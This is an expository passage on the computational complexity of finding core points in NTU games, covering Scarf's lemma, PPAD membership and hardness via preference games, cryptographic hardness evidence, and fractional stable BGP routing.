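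So far the graph has no arrows, only links between neighbours, and its paths end at the starting position and at the solutions J. Kintali presents Scarf's proof in this undirected form and points out that it shows only that the problem is in PPA, the class for parity arguments on undirected graphs. In the basic PPA problem, we are given a graph where no node has more than two neighbours, along with a node that has exactly one, and must find another node with exactly one. PPA contains PPAD, since we can ignore the arrows, but nobody knows whether the two classes are equal. If we knew only that finding a core point is in PPA, it might be harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

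The algorithm doesn't need to be told the direction of the path, because it has just come from one neighbour and moves on to the other. The circuits for END OF THE LINE receive only a single position, which may be in the middle of the path, and must compute which neighbour comes next from that position alone. Tracing the path back to its start to find the direction could take exponentially many steps.

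### Todd's sign rule

Kintali and colleagues solve this with a rule that Michael Todd developed for pivoting algorithms in general, extending Shapley's earlier rule for two-player games. Todd's rule gives every position a plus or minus sign that changes with each pivot. They state it in terms of even and odd permutations, but a determinant expresses the same idea.

Each column of O provides the floor in exactly one row, so we can list the columns of O in row order. O contains one column t that F lacks, and replacing t with column 1 in this list gives an ordered list of the columns of F. The sign of the position is the sign of the determinant of the constraint matrix restricted to these columns, in this order. The determinant is nonzero because the columns of a feasible basis are linearly independent.

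An ordinal pivot reverses the sign. It removes column t, which provided the floor in row p. A column that provided the floor in row q now provides it in row p, and the new column provides it in row q. Column 1 stands in for t before the pivot and for the new column afterwards, so the pivot swaps column 1 with the column that moved from row q to row p, which changes the sign of the determinant.

A feasible pivot also reverses the sign. When t enters F and a column r leaves, column 1 moves to r's place in the order and t takes column 1's old place. This is equivalent to swapping column 1 with r, which reverses the sign of the determinant, and then replacing r with t. The replacement multiplies the determinant by the coefficient of r in the combination that produces t. This coefficient is positive, because the pivot removes only columns with positive coefficients, so the replacement leaves the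 sign unchanged.

By convention, each arrow leaves a positive position by its feasible pivot or a negative position by its ordinal pivot. Every pivot between positions changes the sign, so each position along the way has one arrow in and one arrow out. At the start, the ordered columns form an identity matrix, which has determinant 1, so the starting position is positive and its arrow points outwards.

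The triangle's three rounds show the alternation. Column 1 is the column for A alone.

| Feasible basis | Subordinating set, in row order | Columns for the determinant | Determinant | Next pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | BC, B, C | A, B, C | 1 | feasible |
| A, BC, C | BC, B, C | BC, A, C | −1 | ordinal |
| A, BC, C | CA, BC, C | A, BC, C | 1 | feasible |
| A, BC, CA | CA, BC, C | CA, BC, A | −1 | ordinal |
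| A, BC, CA | CA, AB, BC | CA, A, BC | 1 | feasible |
| AB, BC, CA | CA, AB, BC | CA, AB, BC | 2 | none |

In the last row the two sets agree, so there is nothing to replace. A solution J is the end of a line if its determinant is positive and the start of one if its determinant is negative. END OF THE LINE accepts either, and both yield a core point. Every line has one start and one end, and the given start is the only one that is not a solution, so positive solutions always outnumber negative ones by exactly one. This is stronger than the earlier finding that the total is odd.

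This completes the proof that the problem is in PPAD. The reduction turns a list of coalitions into a pair of matrices, and the matrices into a pair of circuits. Any solution to the resulting END OF THE LINE instance gives a set J whose floors are a core point.

### Why the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard

Nimrod Megiddo and Papadimitriou proved in 1991 that if any problem in TFNP is NP-hard, then NP equals coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers have such proofs. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ.

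An assignment of true and false to the variables that satisfies a logical formula is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula.

If finding a core point were NP-hard, there would be a fast translation from formulas to balanced games, and another from any core point of the game back to the correct answer about whether the formula can be satisfied. Even when the formula is unsatisfiable, the resulting game is balanced, so it has a core point u. Anyone given the formula and u could rebuild the game, check that u is a core point, and apply the second translation to get the answer "no". So u would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, and NP would equal coNP.

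The argument applies only when a solution always exists and a proposed solution can be checked quickly. When couples are involved, a stable assignment may not exist, which is why deciding whether one does can be NP-hard. The public-goods games of Martínez Mori and Toriello always have a core point when no player dislikes any good, but checking whether a proposed point is in the core is co-NP-complete, so the argument does not rule out NP-hardness for these games.

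PPAD-completeness is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find any short, checkable answer, and every problem in PPAD would be easy. Nobody has proved the converse, so PPAD could turn out to be easy even if NP-complete problems are hard. Because a proof that PPAD is hard would also prove that P differs from NP, the case for its hardness has to rest on results about restricted methods of solution and on assumptions from cryptography.

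### Solvers that can only ask questions

One restriction is to hide the circuits, so that the solver can name a node and learn its neighbours but cannot see how they are computed. An opponent can then delay a deterministic solver by making up the graph during the search. When the solver asks about the last known node of the line, the opponent extends the line to a node that has not yet come up. When the solver asks about a node elsewhere, the opponent declares it isolated. With 2^n nodes, the solver needs close to 2^n questions before the opponent runs out of unused nodes.

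A similar limit holds for fixed points. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous function from a solid cube to itself has a fixed point, which the function maps to itself, and finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-complete. Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved in 1989 that a method that learns about the function only by evaluating it can need a number of evaluations exponential in both the number of variables and the number of digits of accuracy.

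Both results concern the worst input. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) proves, without any unproved assumption, that PPAD is also hard on average when everyone can query the same random function. It gives a distribution of PPAD problems that a computer can sample efficiently, but on which any solver limited to polynomially many queries has only a negligible chance of success.

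The construction uses a fixed, enormous hypergraph, whose hyperedges are sets of vertices unrelated to coalitions. The random function gives each vertex a label from 1 to r or leaves it blank. A hyperedge is a solution if no label appears on it exactly once. One hyperedge has only blank vertices and does not count as a solution.

Signed counting guarantees that another solution exists, much as in Todd's rule. Each hyperedge has a value, which is the product over all labels i of (1 − the number of its vertices with label i). This value is 0 exactly when some label appears once. The hyperedges of this hypergraph can be given plus and minus signs so that, for any set of at most r vertices, the signs of the hyperedges containing that set add up to 0. Multiplying out the products then shows that the values, added with these signs, sum to 0 whatever the labels are. The blank hyperedge contributes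 1 or −1, so the others cannot all contribute 0. Counting with signs puts the problem in PPAD, and a simpler version that counts only modulo 2 puts a related problem in PPA.

The search is hard because the hypergraph's hyperedges are spread out. Whichever vertices a solver chooses, its queries reveal a large part of only a few hyperedges, and each of those has a tiny chance of becoming a solution when the remaining labels are revealed.

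Fleming and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT 6 found the PPAD proof after they gave it two of their other results, and that they then simplified the proof and wrote the paper themselves. Their evidence, like all evidence of this type, is limited because hardness for solvers that can only ask questions about the input does not in general carry over to solvers that can read the circuits. In practice, a solver has the full description of its input, and for core points it can read the whole list of coalitions.

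### Assumptions from cryptography

Cryptography can make a readable circuit almost as uninformative as a hidden one. Fleming and colleagues trace the first result of this kind to 2015, when Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen derived the hardness of PPAD from indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. Researchers regard the existence of such obfuscation as a strong assumption, and much of the later work has tried to replace it with more familiar ones.

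The later constructions mostly use a long computation as the line. Each node records the state of the computation after some number of steps, together with a short proof that the state is correct. The next node records the state one step later, with an updated proof, and extra bookkeeping makes it possible to go backwards. The end of the line contains the result of the computation. The proofs must be unambiguous, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a second valid proof of the same statement. Otherwise a solver could invent false nodes and find the end of a different line without doing the computation.

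Several assumptions support proofs of this kind:

- Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations modulo some integer, when each equation contains a small random error. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, assume that it is sub-exponentially hard. This means that even an algorithm allowed about 2^(n^c) steps, for some small constant c, would fail.
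- The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem gives g^a and g^b in a suitable finite group, for secret a and b, and asks for a way to tell g^(ab) from a random element. Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the Decisional Diffie-Hellman Assumption*, again assume sub-exponential hardness.
- Iterated squaring means squaring a number over and over modulo a large composite number whose factors are secret. Cryptographers assume that no shortcut gives the final value. By 2022 they had shown that this assumption, together with the polynomial hardness of LWE, makes PPAD hard. Polynomial hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so it is a weaker assumption than sub-exponential hardness.

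The latest result of this type comes from Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*. They assume only the polynomial hardness of LWE and what they call "a widely believed complexity assumption". Fleming and colleagues (2026) replace all such assumptions with an idealised random function, and leave open whether a standard assumption could replace that function.

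Fleming and colleagues also find that their result needed a new approach. As far as they know, all earlier proofs of average-case hardness for PPAD established it for UEoPL, a much more structured subclass. Its problems have a line on which a measure of progress rises at every step, and evidence of a second line also counts as a solution. In the random-function setting, a solver with unlimited computing time needs only polynomially many queries to solve such problems, so the number of queries needed cannot make them hard, as it does for PPAD.

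The weakest common assumption in cryptography is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has derived the hardness of PPAD, or of any other standard subclass of TFNP, from this assumption.

### If PPAD were in FP

A polynomial-time algorithm for any one PPAD-complete problem would make all the others solvable in polynomial time, including finding core points, Nash equilibria of two-player games and approximate Brouwer fixed points.

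It would also refute some of the assumptions above. LWE and the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem would have sub-exponential algorithms. By the 2025 result, either LWE would have a polynomial-time algorithm or the accompanying complexity assumption would be false. Variants of LWE underlie new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, so cryptographers have strong reasons to look for weaknesses in it. Their failure to find any is indirect evidence that core points are hard to compute.

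The damage would have limits. A sub-exponential attack can still be too slow at the key sizes used in practice. Encryption that relies only on one-way functions might remain secure, since nobody has linked those to PPAD. The discovery also would not show that P equals NP.

This evidence also concerns particular inputs. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the reduction to core points turns hard lines into hard lists of coalitions, but those lists encode circuits and need not resemble the preferences of real groups. Scarf's algorithm finished on all 11,000 random inputs with couples that Biró and colleagues tested, which is compatible with PPAD being as hard as anyone believes.

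### Finding the end of one particular path

The end of any line is a valid answer to END OF THE LINE. In a stricter problem, OTHER END OF THIS LINE, the answer must be the end of the line that begins at the given start. Papadimitriou proved that this stricter problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. Following a line requires remembering only the current node, so the stricter problem lies in PSPACE. It probably lies outside TFNP, because there is no apparent quick way to check that a given end belongs to the right line.

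Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved a corresponding result for the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which finds a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path of pivots. The user first picks one of the players' strategies, and different picks can lead to different equilibria. Finding even one of the equilibria that the algorithm can reach from these picks is PSPACE-complete. Unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such an equilibrium in every game, although some other equilibrium of the same game may be easier to find.

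Goldberg and colleagues prove this by building a game in which the algorithm's path has to follow a given line to its end. The user picks the strategy that starts the algorithm, and a different pick could have sent the path elsewhere. They therefore place two copies of the game inside a larger one, so that whichever strategy the user picks, at least one copy does not contain it. The equilibrium in that copy encodes the end of the given line.

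Scarf's algorithm follows the path in Scarf's lemma and stores two sets of columns at a time, so finding the particular endpoint it reaches is in PSPACE. No published proof appears to show that the task is PSPACE-complete. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) discusses "Scarf's algorithm" among other path-following methods in connection with PSPACE, but the name there refers to a different procedure of his, for approximate equilibria of games with several players.

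The PPAD-completeness of finding core points does not settle the matter. An ordinary reduction must translate solutions correctly, but it does not constrain how an algorithm reaches them. Scarf's path in the translated game could end at a core point that encodes the end of some other line. Goldberg and colleagues note that local search problems have a stricter type of reduction that preserves the behaviour of the search, but nobody has an equivalent for PPAD.

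Nor do the exponentially long paths that Faenza and colleagues cite, since another method reaches the very solution at their end in polynomial time.

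## The proof that finding a core point is PPAD-hard

Membership in PPAD limits how hard it can be to find a core point. To show that the problem is as hard as any in PPAD, we need a reduction from a problem known to be PPAD-complete. The reduction must turn each instance of that problem into a list of coalitions, and turn any core point of the resulting game back into a solution of the instance.

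In 2008 Kintali proved that finding the set J in Scarf's lemma is PPAD-complete, and listed the core among the problems still open. His result did not settle it, because many matrices satisfy the lemma's assumptions without coming from a game, and the hard cases could have been among those. Kintali and colleagues closed the gap in a preprint the following year, which a journal published in 2013. Their proof is a chain of four reductions:

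1. A fixed-point problem in a three-dimensional cube reduces to finding an equilibrium of a preference game, a type of game they invented for the purpose.
2. Every preference game reduces to one in which each player has preferences involving only a few others.
3. Finding an equilibrium of such a game reduces to finding a fractional stable matching.
4. Finding a fractional stable matching reduces to finding a core point.

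### Preference games

In a preference game, every player spreads one unit of weight over the players, itself included. Player i may put no more weight on player j than j puts on itself. Each player also has a list of players in order of preference, ending with itself. In an equilibrium, i puts weight on a player only if i has put as much weight as possible on everyone higher on i's list.

Kintali and colleagues compare the players to bloggers. A blogger can write original posts or copy from blogs she prefers to her own, but she cannot copy more from a blog than its owner has written.

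A player's value is the weight it puts on itself. Suppose players A, B and C have the lists (B, A), (C, B) and (A, C). A puts as much weight as it can on B, which is b, and the rest on itself, so A's value is a = 1 − b. Likewise, b = 1 − c and c = 1 − a. Substituting gives a = 1 − a, so in the only equilibrium all three values are 1/2.

With two players who each prefer the other, the equations are a = 1 − b and b = 1 − a. Any split of 1 between a and b satisfies them, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The equations for a cycle have a unique solution exactly when its length is odd.

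Every preference game has an equilibrium, by standard fixed-point theorems, but finding one is difficult. A single linear program cannot describe the equilibria in general, because the average of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium and so the set of equilibria need not be convex. In an example from the preprint, a player x has the list (a, b, c, x). In one equilibrium, the values of a, b and c are 1/2, 1 and 0, so x puts 1/2 on a and 1/2 on b. In another, the values are 1/2, 0 and 1, so x puts 1/2 on a and 1/2 on c. In the average, a, b and c each have the value 1/2, and x puts 1/2 on a, 1/4 on b and 1/4 on c. This is not an equilibrium, because x prefers b to c and could move its weight from c to b. There is an easy method for preferences with a certain kind of symmetry.

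### Arithmetic with preference lists

A new player can be used to do arithmetic on the values of existing players. If X and then Y come before the new player on its list, it puts as much weight as it can on X, then on Y, and keeps the rest. Its value is 1 minus the values of X and Y, or 0 if they add up to more than 1. The existing players' weights do not change, since none of them has the new player on its list.

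The proof uses small groups of new players, called gadgets, to perform the necessary operations. In the table, v is the value of X. For a gadget with two inputs, v1 and v2 are the values of X and Y.

| Gadget | New players and their lists | Resulting value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | N: (X, N) | 1 − v | 0.3 gives 0.7 |
| COPY | NOT, applied twice | v | 0.3 gives 0.3 |
| SUM | S1: (X, Y, S1); S: (S1, S) | min(1, v1 + v2) | 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.7 |
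| DIFF | D1: (X, D1); D: (D1, Y, D) | max(0, v1 − v2) | 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.5 |
| DOUBLE | SUM of X and a copy of X | min(1, 2v) | 0.3 gives 0.6 |
| HALF | H1: (X, H1); H: (H1, H2, H); H2: (H1, H3, H2); H3: (H1, H, H3) | v/2 | 0.6 gives 0.3 |

In SUM, with inputs 0.3 and 0.4, S1 keeps 0.3, and S puts 0.3 on S1 and keeps the sum, 0.7. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, S1 has nothing left and S keeps its whole unit, so the sum is capped at 1. The preprint misprints the formula for SUM with "max" in place of "min", and the formula for DIFF with "min" in place of "max".

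In DIFF, with inputs 0.8 and 0.3, D1 keeps 0.2. D then puts 0.2 on D1 and 0.3 on Y, and keeps 0.5.

HALF uses an odd cycle. If X has value 0.6, H1 keeps 0.4. The players H, H2 and H3 each put 0.4 on H1 first, which leaves each of them 0.6 to divide between the next player in the cycle and itself. Their values h, h2 and h3 satisfy

h = 0.6 − h2, h2 = 0.6 − h3, h3 = 0.6 − h.

The only solution is 0.3 for each. Kintali's 2008 paper uses a cycle of five nodes in a directed graph for the same purpose. A cycle of two players would not work, because it would allow any split of the 0.6.

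Logic gates need no new constructions. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, NOT works as it is, and SUM acts as OR, since min(1, v1 + v2) is 1 whenever either input is 1. AND is the negation of "not X or not Y". A player that lists nobody but itself gives the constant 1, and repeated halving gives 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

### A comparison that fails when its inputs are close

The remaining gadget, LESS, compares two values, v1 and v2. It takes their difference with DIFF and then doubles the result ten times, which multiplies a positive difference by 1,024, up to the limit of 1. LESS therefore gives 0 if v1 is no larger than v2 and, despite its name, 1 if v1 exceeds v2 by at least 1/1,024. For smaller positive differences, it gives a fraction that is neither true nor false. For example, a difference of 1/4,096 gives 1/4.

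More doublings narrow this zone of failure but cannot remove it. If an exact comparison existed, giving 1 when its first input is at least as large as its second and 0 otherwise, we could use it to build a player X whose value must be 0 if X is at least 1/2 and 1 if X is below 1/2. No value satisfies this, so the game would have no equilibrium, but every preference game has one.

### The fixed-point problem

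The starting point is a discrete version of Brouwer's theorem, which Daskalakis and colleagues used to prove that finding Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete. It divides a cube into small cubes, called cubelets, with 2^n of them along each side. If n is 100, there are 2^300 cubelets, or about 2 × 10^90. A circuit takes the position of a cubelet, written as three n-bit numbers, and returns one of four directions:

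(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (−1, −1, −1).

The directions on the outer faces of the cube point inwards, following rules that Kintali sets out. A cubelet whose first coordinate is 0 gets the direction (1, 0, 0), one whose second coordinate is 0 gets (0, 1, 0), and one whose third coordinate is 0 gets (0, 0, 1). A cubelet at the far end of any coordinate gets (−1, −1, −1). Where these rules conflict, as they do along the edges, the circuit may output any of the directions they give.

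A solution is a corner point of the grid whose eight surrounding cubelets have all four directions among them. Brouwer's theorem suggests why one should exist. A continuous function can move each point a tiny distance in the direction of its cubelet, changing direction gradually from one cubelet to the next. The function keeps every point inside the cube, so by the theorem some point stays where it is. The directions around that point must cancel out, and these four vectors cancel only when all are present in equal amounts.

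The problem is PPAD-complete because any line from END OF THE LINE can be embedded in a cube. Roughly, the proof draws the line as a thin tube through the cube and chooses the directions so that all four directions meet only at the tube's ends. The circuit can then compute the direction at any cubelet from the neighbours of a single node.

### Running the circuit inside a game

Kintali and colleagues build a preference game with three coordinate players, whose values x, y and z represent a point in the cube. The other players compute the circuit's output near that point and feed it back into x, y and z. The feedback leaves the three values unchanged only near a solution.

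The game first converts each value into bits. Suppose x is 0.7 and n is 3. The gadgets compare 0.7 with 1/2, which gives the bit 1, and subtract 1/2 to leave 0.2. They compare 0.2 with 1/4, which gives 0, and then with 1/8, which gives 1. The bits 101 stand for cubelet number 5, which runs from 0.625 to 0.75. Each comparison is a LESS gadget. The game halves the bit player's value i times and applies DIFF, which subtracts 1/2^i only when bit i is 1. The bits go into a copy of the circuit in which each gate is a gadget.

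The conversion fails when x is slightly above a boundary between cubelets, because a LESS gadget then returns a fraction and the rest of the circuit computes with meaningless inputs. The game has to handle this case because a solution is a corner where cubelets meet, and so lies on their boundaries.

Following Daskalakis and colleagues, the proof runs many copies of the circuit at slightly different points around (x, y, z) and averages the results. The number of points needed is a large constant that does not depend on n. For example, there could be 32 positions along each axis, or 32,768 points in total. If the whole group of points is narrower than a cubelet, it crosses at most one boundary along each axis. If neighbouring positions are also further apart than the width of the zone in which LESS fails, at most one of the 32 positions along each axis falls in that zone. At most 3/32 of the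 points, or about 9%, then give meaningless results.

Each circuit reports its direction with six bits, one for a move up and one for a move down along each axis. The direction (1, 0, 0) sets only the "up" bit for x, and (−1, −1, −1) sets all three "down" bits. HALF and SUM gadgets average each bit over all the points. The game then sets

x = x + α × (average of "up") − α × (average of "down"),

where α is a tiny constant, and does the same for y and z. The x on the right is a copy of the coordinate player, and the coordinate player itself is the final player of the DIFF gadget that computes the right-hand side. Away from the faces of the cube, the equation can hold only if the two averages are equal for every axis.

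All four directions must therefore appear. If every point gave a valid result, each direction would have to come from exactly a quarter of the points. If up to 3/32 of the points give arbitrary results, each direction must still come from at least 1/4 − 2 × 3/32 = 1/16 of the points. The points with valid results lie in at most eight cubelets around a single corner, so this corner is a solution. Rounding x, y and z to the nearest grid corner finds it.

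Near the faces, the equation cannot hold because the directions point inwards. A simpler form of feedback in the preprint shows why this boundary rule matters. It uses OR, AND and NOT gadgets to compute a number for each axis. All three numbers are 0 when the four directions are present, and at least one is 1 when they are not. The game then adds these numbers to the coordinates. SUM stops at 1, so a coordinate that is already 1 cannot rise. As described, this feedback therefore makes x = y = z = 1 an equilibrium for every circuit, although this corner of the cube is never a solution. Subtracting the "down" average removes that equilibrium, because the circuit returns (−1, −1, −1) at the corner and the coordinates would have to fall.

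The game stays small compared with the cube. If n is 100, a comparison that fails only within 2^−110 of a boundary needs 110 doublings, which take a few hundred players. The total number of players grows polynomially with n and the size of the circuit, so finding an equilibrium of a preference game is PPAD-hard. Kintali and colleagues extend the argument to equilibria with small errors by adding more LESS gadgets, which keep the errors from building up from gate to gate.

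### Limiting how many players prefer the same one

For each player i, the next reduction creates a coalition for every subset of the players who prefer i to themselves. If 100 players preferred i to themselves, this would require 2^100 coalitions, so the proof first has to spread these preferences across more players.

The proof uses copies to limit how many lists each player appears on. Suppose several players list i. A chain of COPY gadgets produces players i1, i2, i3 and so on with the same value as i, each a copy of the one before. Each player who listed i now lists a different copy. Each player then appears on at most two other players' lists, those of the next copy in the chain and one original player.

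A player's degree is the number of players it lists plus the number who list it. Every player in the gadgets lists at most two others, and with enough copies, every player has degree at most 3. Kintali and colleagues therefore conclude that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in preference games of degree 3.

They also show how to shorten a long list, so that the same bounds apply to preference games that do not come from gadgets. Suppose that a player i has the list (a, b, c, d, i). Replace i with three players:

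- i1 has the list (a, b, i1).
- i′ has the list (i1, i′).
- i2 has the list (i′, c, d, i2).

If a and b have values 0.2 and 0.3, i1 keeps 0.5, and so does i′. This is the weight the original player i would have put on a and b. The player i2 first puts 0.5 on i′, which leaves 0.5 for c, d and itself, just as i would have had.

### From preference games to fractional stable matching

In a fractional stable matching, every hyperedge e must have a member whose full unit of weight lies on hyperedges that it likes at least as much as e. The reduction has to use this condition to enforce the rule "fill your favourites first".

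For each player i of the preference game, the hypergraph has two vertices, i and a marker i*. Player i owns the following hyperedges:

- {i*}, which contains the marker alone;
- {i, i*} together with any subset of the players who prefer i to themselves, including the empty subset.

The marker shows who owns a hyperedge. If i and j each prefer the other to themselves, a plain hyperedge {i, j} could stand for i putting weight on j or for j putting weight on i. The hyperedges {i, i*, j} and {j, j*, i} distinguish these two cases.

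Each vertex i ranks its hyperedges by owner, in the order of i's list in the preference game, so the hyperedges i owns come last. Among hyperedges with the same owner, i prefers any hyperedge to a smaller one inside it. The marker i* also prefers any hyperedge to a smaller one inside it, and ranks {i*} last.

To turn a fractional stable matching back into an equilibrium, let j's weight on itself be the total weight of the hyperedges that contain both j and j*, and let i's weight on j be the total weight of the hyperedges that contain i, j and j*. These weights meet all the requirements of an equilibrium.

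First, i cannot put more weight on j than j puts on itself, because the hyperedges that count towards i's weight on j also count towards j's weight on itself.

Second, each player i uses its full unit. The hyperedge {i, i*} must have a contented member. If that member is i, then i has used its full unit. If it is the marker i*, then the marker's full unit lies on hyperedges that also contain i, so i has used its full unit.

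Third, every player puts as much weight as it can on the players it prefers before putting any on those it likes less. Suppose that i prefers j to itself but puts less than the maximum weight on j. Then some hyperedge e with positive weight contains j and j* but not i. Adding i to e gives another hyperedge of the system, f, which must have a contented member. No member of e can be that member, because each has some weight on e and likes e less than f. So the contented member is i. All of i's weight therefore lies on hyperedges that it likes at least as much as f, so i puts no weight on anyone it likes less than j.

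The reduction reproduces the earlier triangle of pairs when applied to the three players with lists (B, A), (C, B) and (A, C). A's favourite hyperedge is {B, B*, A}, which corresponds to the pair AB, followed by {A, A*, C}, which corresponds to CA. B prefers {C, C*, B} to {B, B*, A}, and C prefers {A, A*, C} to {C, C*, B}. The stable matching gives weight 1/2 to each of these three hyperedges and to each of {A*}, {B*} and {C*}. The players' values in the preference game are therefore 1/2, as before.

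The translation also works in the other direction, though the hardness proof does not need it. Suppose that j has value 0.9, that P puts 0.6 on j and that Q puts 0.2 on j. The corresponding matching gives j's hyperedges these weights:

| Hyperedge | Weight |
|---|---|
| {j, j*, P, Q} | 0.2 |
| {j, j*, P} | 0.4 |
| {j, j*} | 0.3 |
| {j*} | 0.1 |

P belongs to hyperedges with total weight 0.6, Q to one with weight 0.2, and j to three with total weight 0.9. The hyperedges with positive weight always form a nested sequence like this one.

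If at most two other players prefer a given player to themselves, that player owns at most five hyperedges, each with at most four vertices. For a preference game with n players of degree 3, the hypergraph therefore has 2n vertices and at most 5n hyperedges, and each vertex belongs to at most six hyperedges.

### From fractional stable matching to the core

The last reduction turns each vertex into a player of an NTU game and each hyperedge into a coalition with a single utility vector. Each member's utility is the rank of the hyperedge in that member's preferences, where the least preferred hyperedge has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. For all other coalitions, the game follows the definition of CORE-BALANCED-NTU.

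Suppose a solver returns a core point u. The linear program that checks whether all the players together can attain u also produces the weights. A coalition S gets a weight x_S only if it can give every member at least their entry in u, and a player gets weight on being alone only if their entry is 0.

In the triangle without its markers, the core point is (1, 1, 1) and each pair gives both its members at least 1. The program is therefore

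x_AB + x_CA = 1, x_AB + x_BC = 1, x_BC + x_CA = 1,

and its only solution gives each pair weight 1/2.

The weights always form a fractional stable matching. No hyperedge S blocks u, so some member i of S has at least as much in u as S would give. Every coalition that contains i and has positive weight gives i at least i's entry in u, and so at least as much as S would. Since i ranks S at 1 or higher, i's entry in u is positive, so the coalition of i alone has no weight. The full unit of i's weight therefore lies on hyperedges that i likes at least as much as S, which makes i the contented member of S.

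In the preprint's slightly different version, every player has a dummy partner with whom it can earn 0, and the linear program leaves out the variables for players being alone. Each dummy partner then belongs to only one coalition in the program, and if that coalition has weight 0, the partner's equation becomes 0 = 1. Including the variables for being alone repairs the program and makes the dummy partners unnecessary.

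Given a core point, the linear program produces weights on the coalitions. Adding up the right weights gives the values of the coordinate players, and rounding these values gives a corner of the grid with all four directions around it. That corner marks an end of the original line. Every step in this chain of reductions takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for finding core points would put PPAD in FP.

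### What the theorem covers

The problem is PPAD-hard even if the solver may return any core point. Finding the fairest one, or the one with the highest total utility, is at least as hard, since the answer would still be a core point.

The games in the proof have one utility vector per coalition and at most four members in each coalition. Limiting coalitions to four members, or each player to six coalitions, therefore does not make the general problem tractable. Csáji lowered both numbers to three in 2026. His proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits whose values can be 0, 1 or undefined, and does not need a cube or an average over sampled points. In his hypergraphs, a linear program can quickly turn any fractional stable matching into one with whole-number weights, so his result separately confirms that finding a fractional stable matching is hard. The short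 reduction above extends that hardness to finding a core point.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the hard games in its proof are large. With 32,768 sampled points, a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes more than 32 million gates, each with at least one player. Their size doesn't matter for a proof about growth rates, but it means the theorem gives no estimate of how hard it is to find a core point in a game with 50 or 500 players.

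The theorem also applies only to some input formats. Hardness carries over to any format that can express these short lists without making them much longer. It does not carry over to tables that must have a line for each of the 2^n possible coalitions, because the reduction would need exponential time to write one out. With such a table, the problem can even be easy. For example, if each player has only three possible utility levels, an algorithm can check all 3^n candidates for a core point in time polynomial in the size of the table, because 3^n is less than the square of the number of lines.

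The proof also depends on two features of the game. First, players cannot transfer utility to one another, which rules out the linear program that finds core points in games with transferable utility. Second, all the players together can attain every payoff vector that a balanced collection supports. If the whole group faces tighter limits, a solver must first determine whether a core point exists, and the theorem does not address how hard that is.

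## Stable routing, kernels and other problems of the same difficulty

Preference games also translate into problems about internet routing, directed graphs and network formation. Kintali and colleagues proved that these problems are PPAD-complete too, so a fast method for any of them would also give a fast way to find core points.

### Internet routes that never settle

The internet joins many separately run networks, such as those of phone companies and universities. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network chooses its route to a destination from those its neighbours offer, and tells its neighbours which route it chose. It may not choose the shortest route, because it may have commercial reasons to avoid some neighbours. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, described BGP as a distributed method for solving what they called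 the stable paths problem.

The input is a graph with a destination d. Every other node stands for a network and has a list of paths to d, in order of preference. A node can use a path only if the next node on it uses the rest of that path. A solution is stable if no node can switch to an available path it prefers.

Some inputs have no stable solution. Place three nodes A, B and C in a ring around d. Each node can reach d directly or through its clockwise neighbour, and prefers to go through the neighbour:

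- A prefers A→B→d to A→d.
- B prefers B→C→d to B→d.
- C prefers C→A→d to C→d.

Suppose A goes directly. Then C goes through A, which leaves B with only its direct path. But once B goes directly, A prefers to go through B. Now suppose A does not go directly. Then C has only its direct path, so B goes through C. This leaves A with only its direct path, so A would take it.

Networks with these preferences keep switching paths. If all three start with their direct paths, A may switch to the path through B. B then switches to the path through C, which breaks A's path and sends A back to its direct one. C now switches to the path through A, and the pattern repeats around the ring forever. Kintali and colleagues note that engineers have observed oscillating routes on the real internet. These oscillations add overhead, deliver packets out of order and make faults harder to trace.

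### Fractional stable paths

Haxell and Wilfong (2008), in *A fractional model of the border gateway protocol (BGP)*, allow each node to divide one unit of weight among its paths. Write w_v(P) for the weight that node v puts on path P. A final segment of a path is what remains after removing one or more nodes from its start, so B→d is a final segment of A→B→d. A feasible solution meets two conditions:

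- Unity: the weights that v puts on its paths sum to at most 1.
- Tree: if S is a path that starts at another node u, the weights that v puts on paths ending in S sum to at most w_u(S).

The tree condition is the fractional version of the rule that a node can use a path only if the next node uses the rest of it. It applies to each node separately, so if B puts weight 1/2 on its direct path, any number of other nodes may each put up to 1/2 on paths that end in B→d. The weights are therefore shares of each node's own traffic, and the model does not account for congestion on the links.

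A feasible solution is stable if, for every node v and every path Q on v's list, at least one of two things prevents v from moving weight to Q from something worse:

- v has used its whole unit, all of it on paths that it likes at least as much as Q.
- Q has a final segment S, starting at some node u, that v has already used to the limit w_u(S), and v likes every path on which it did so at least as much as Q.

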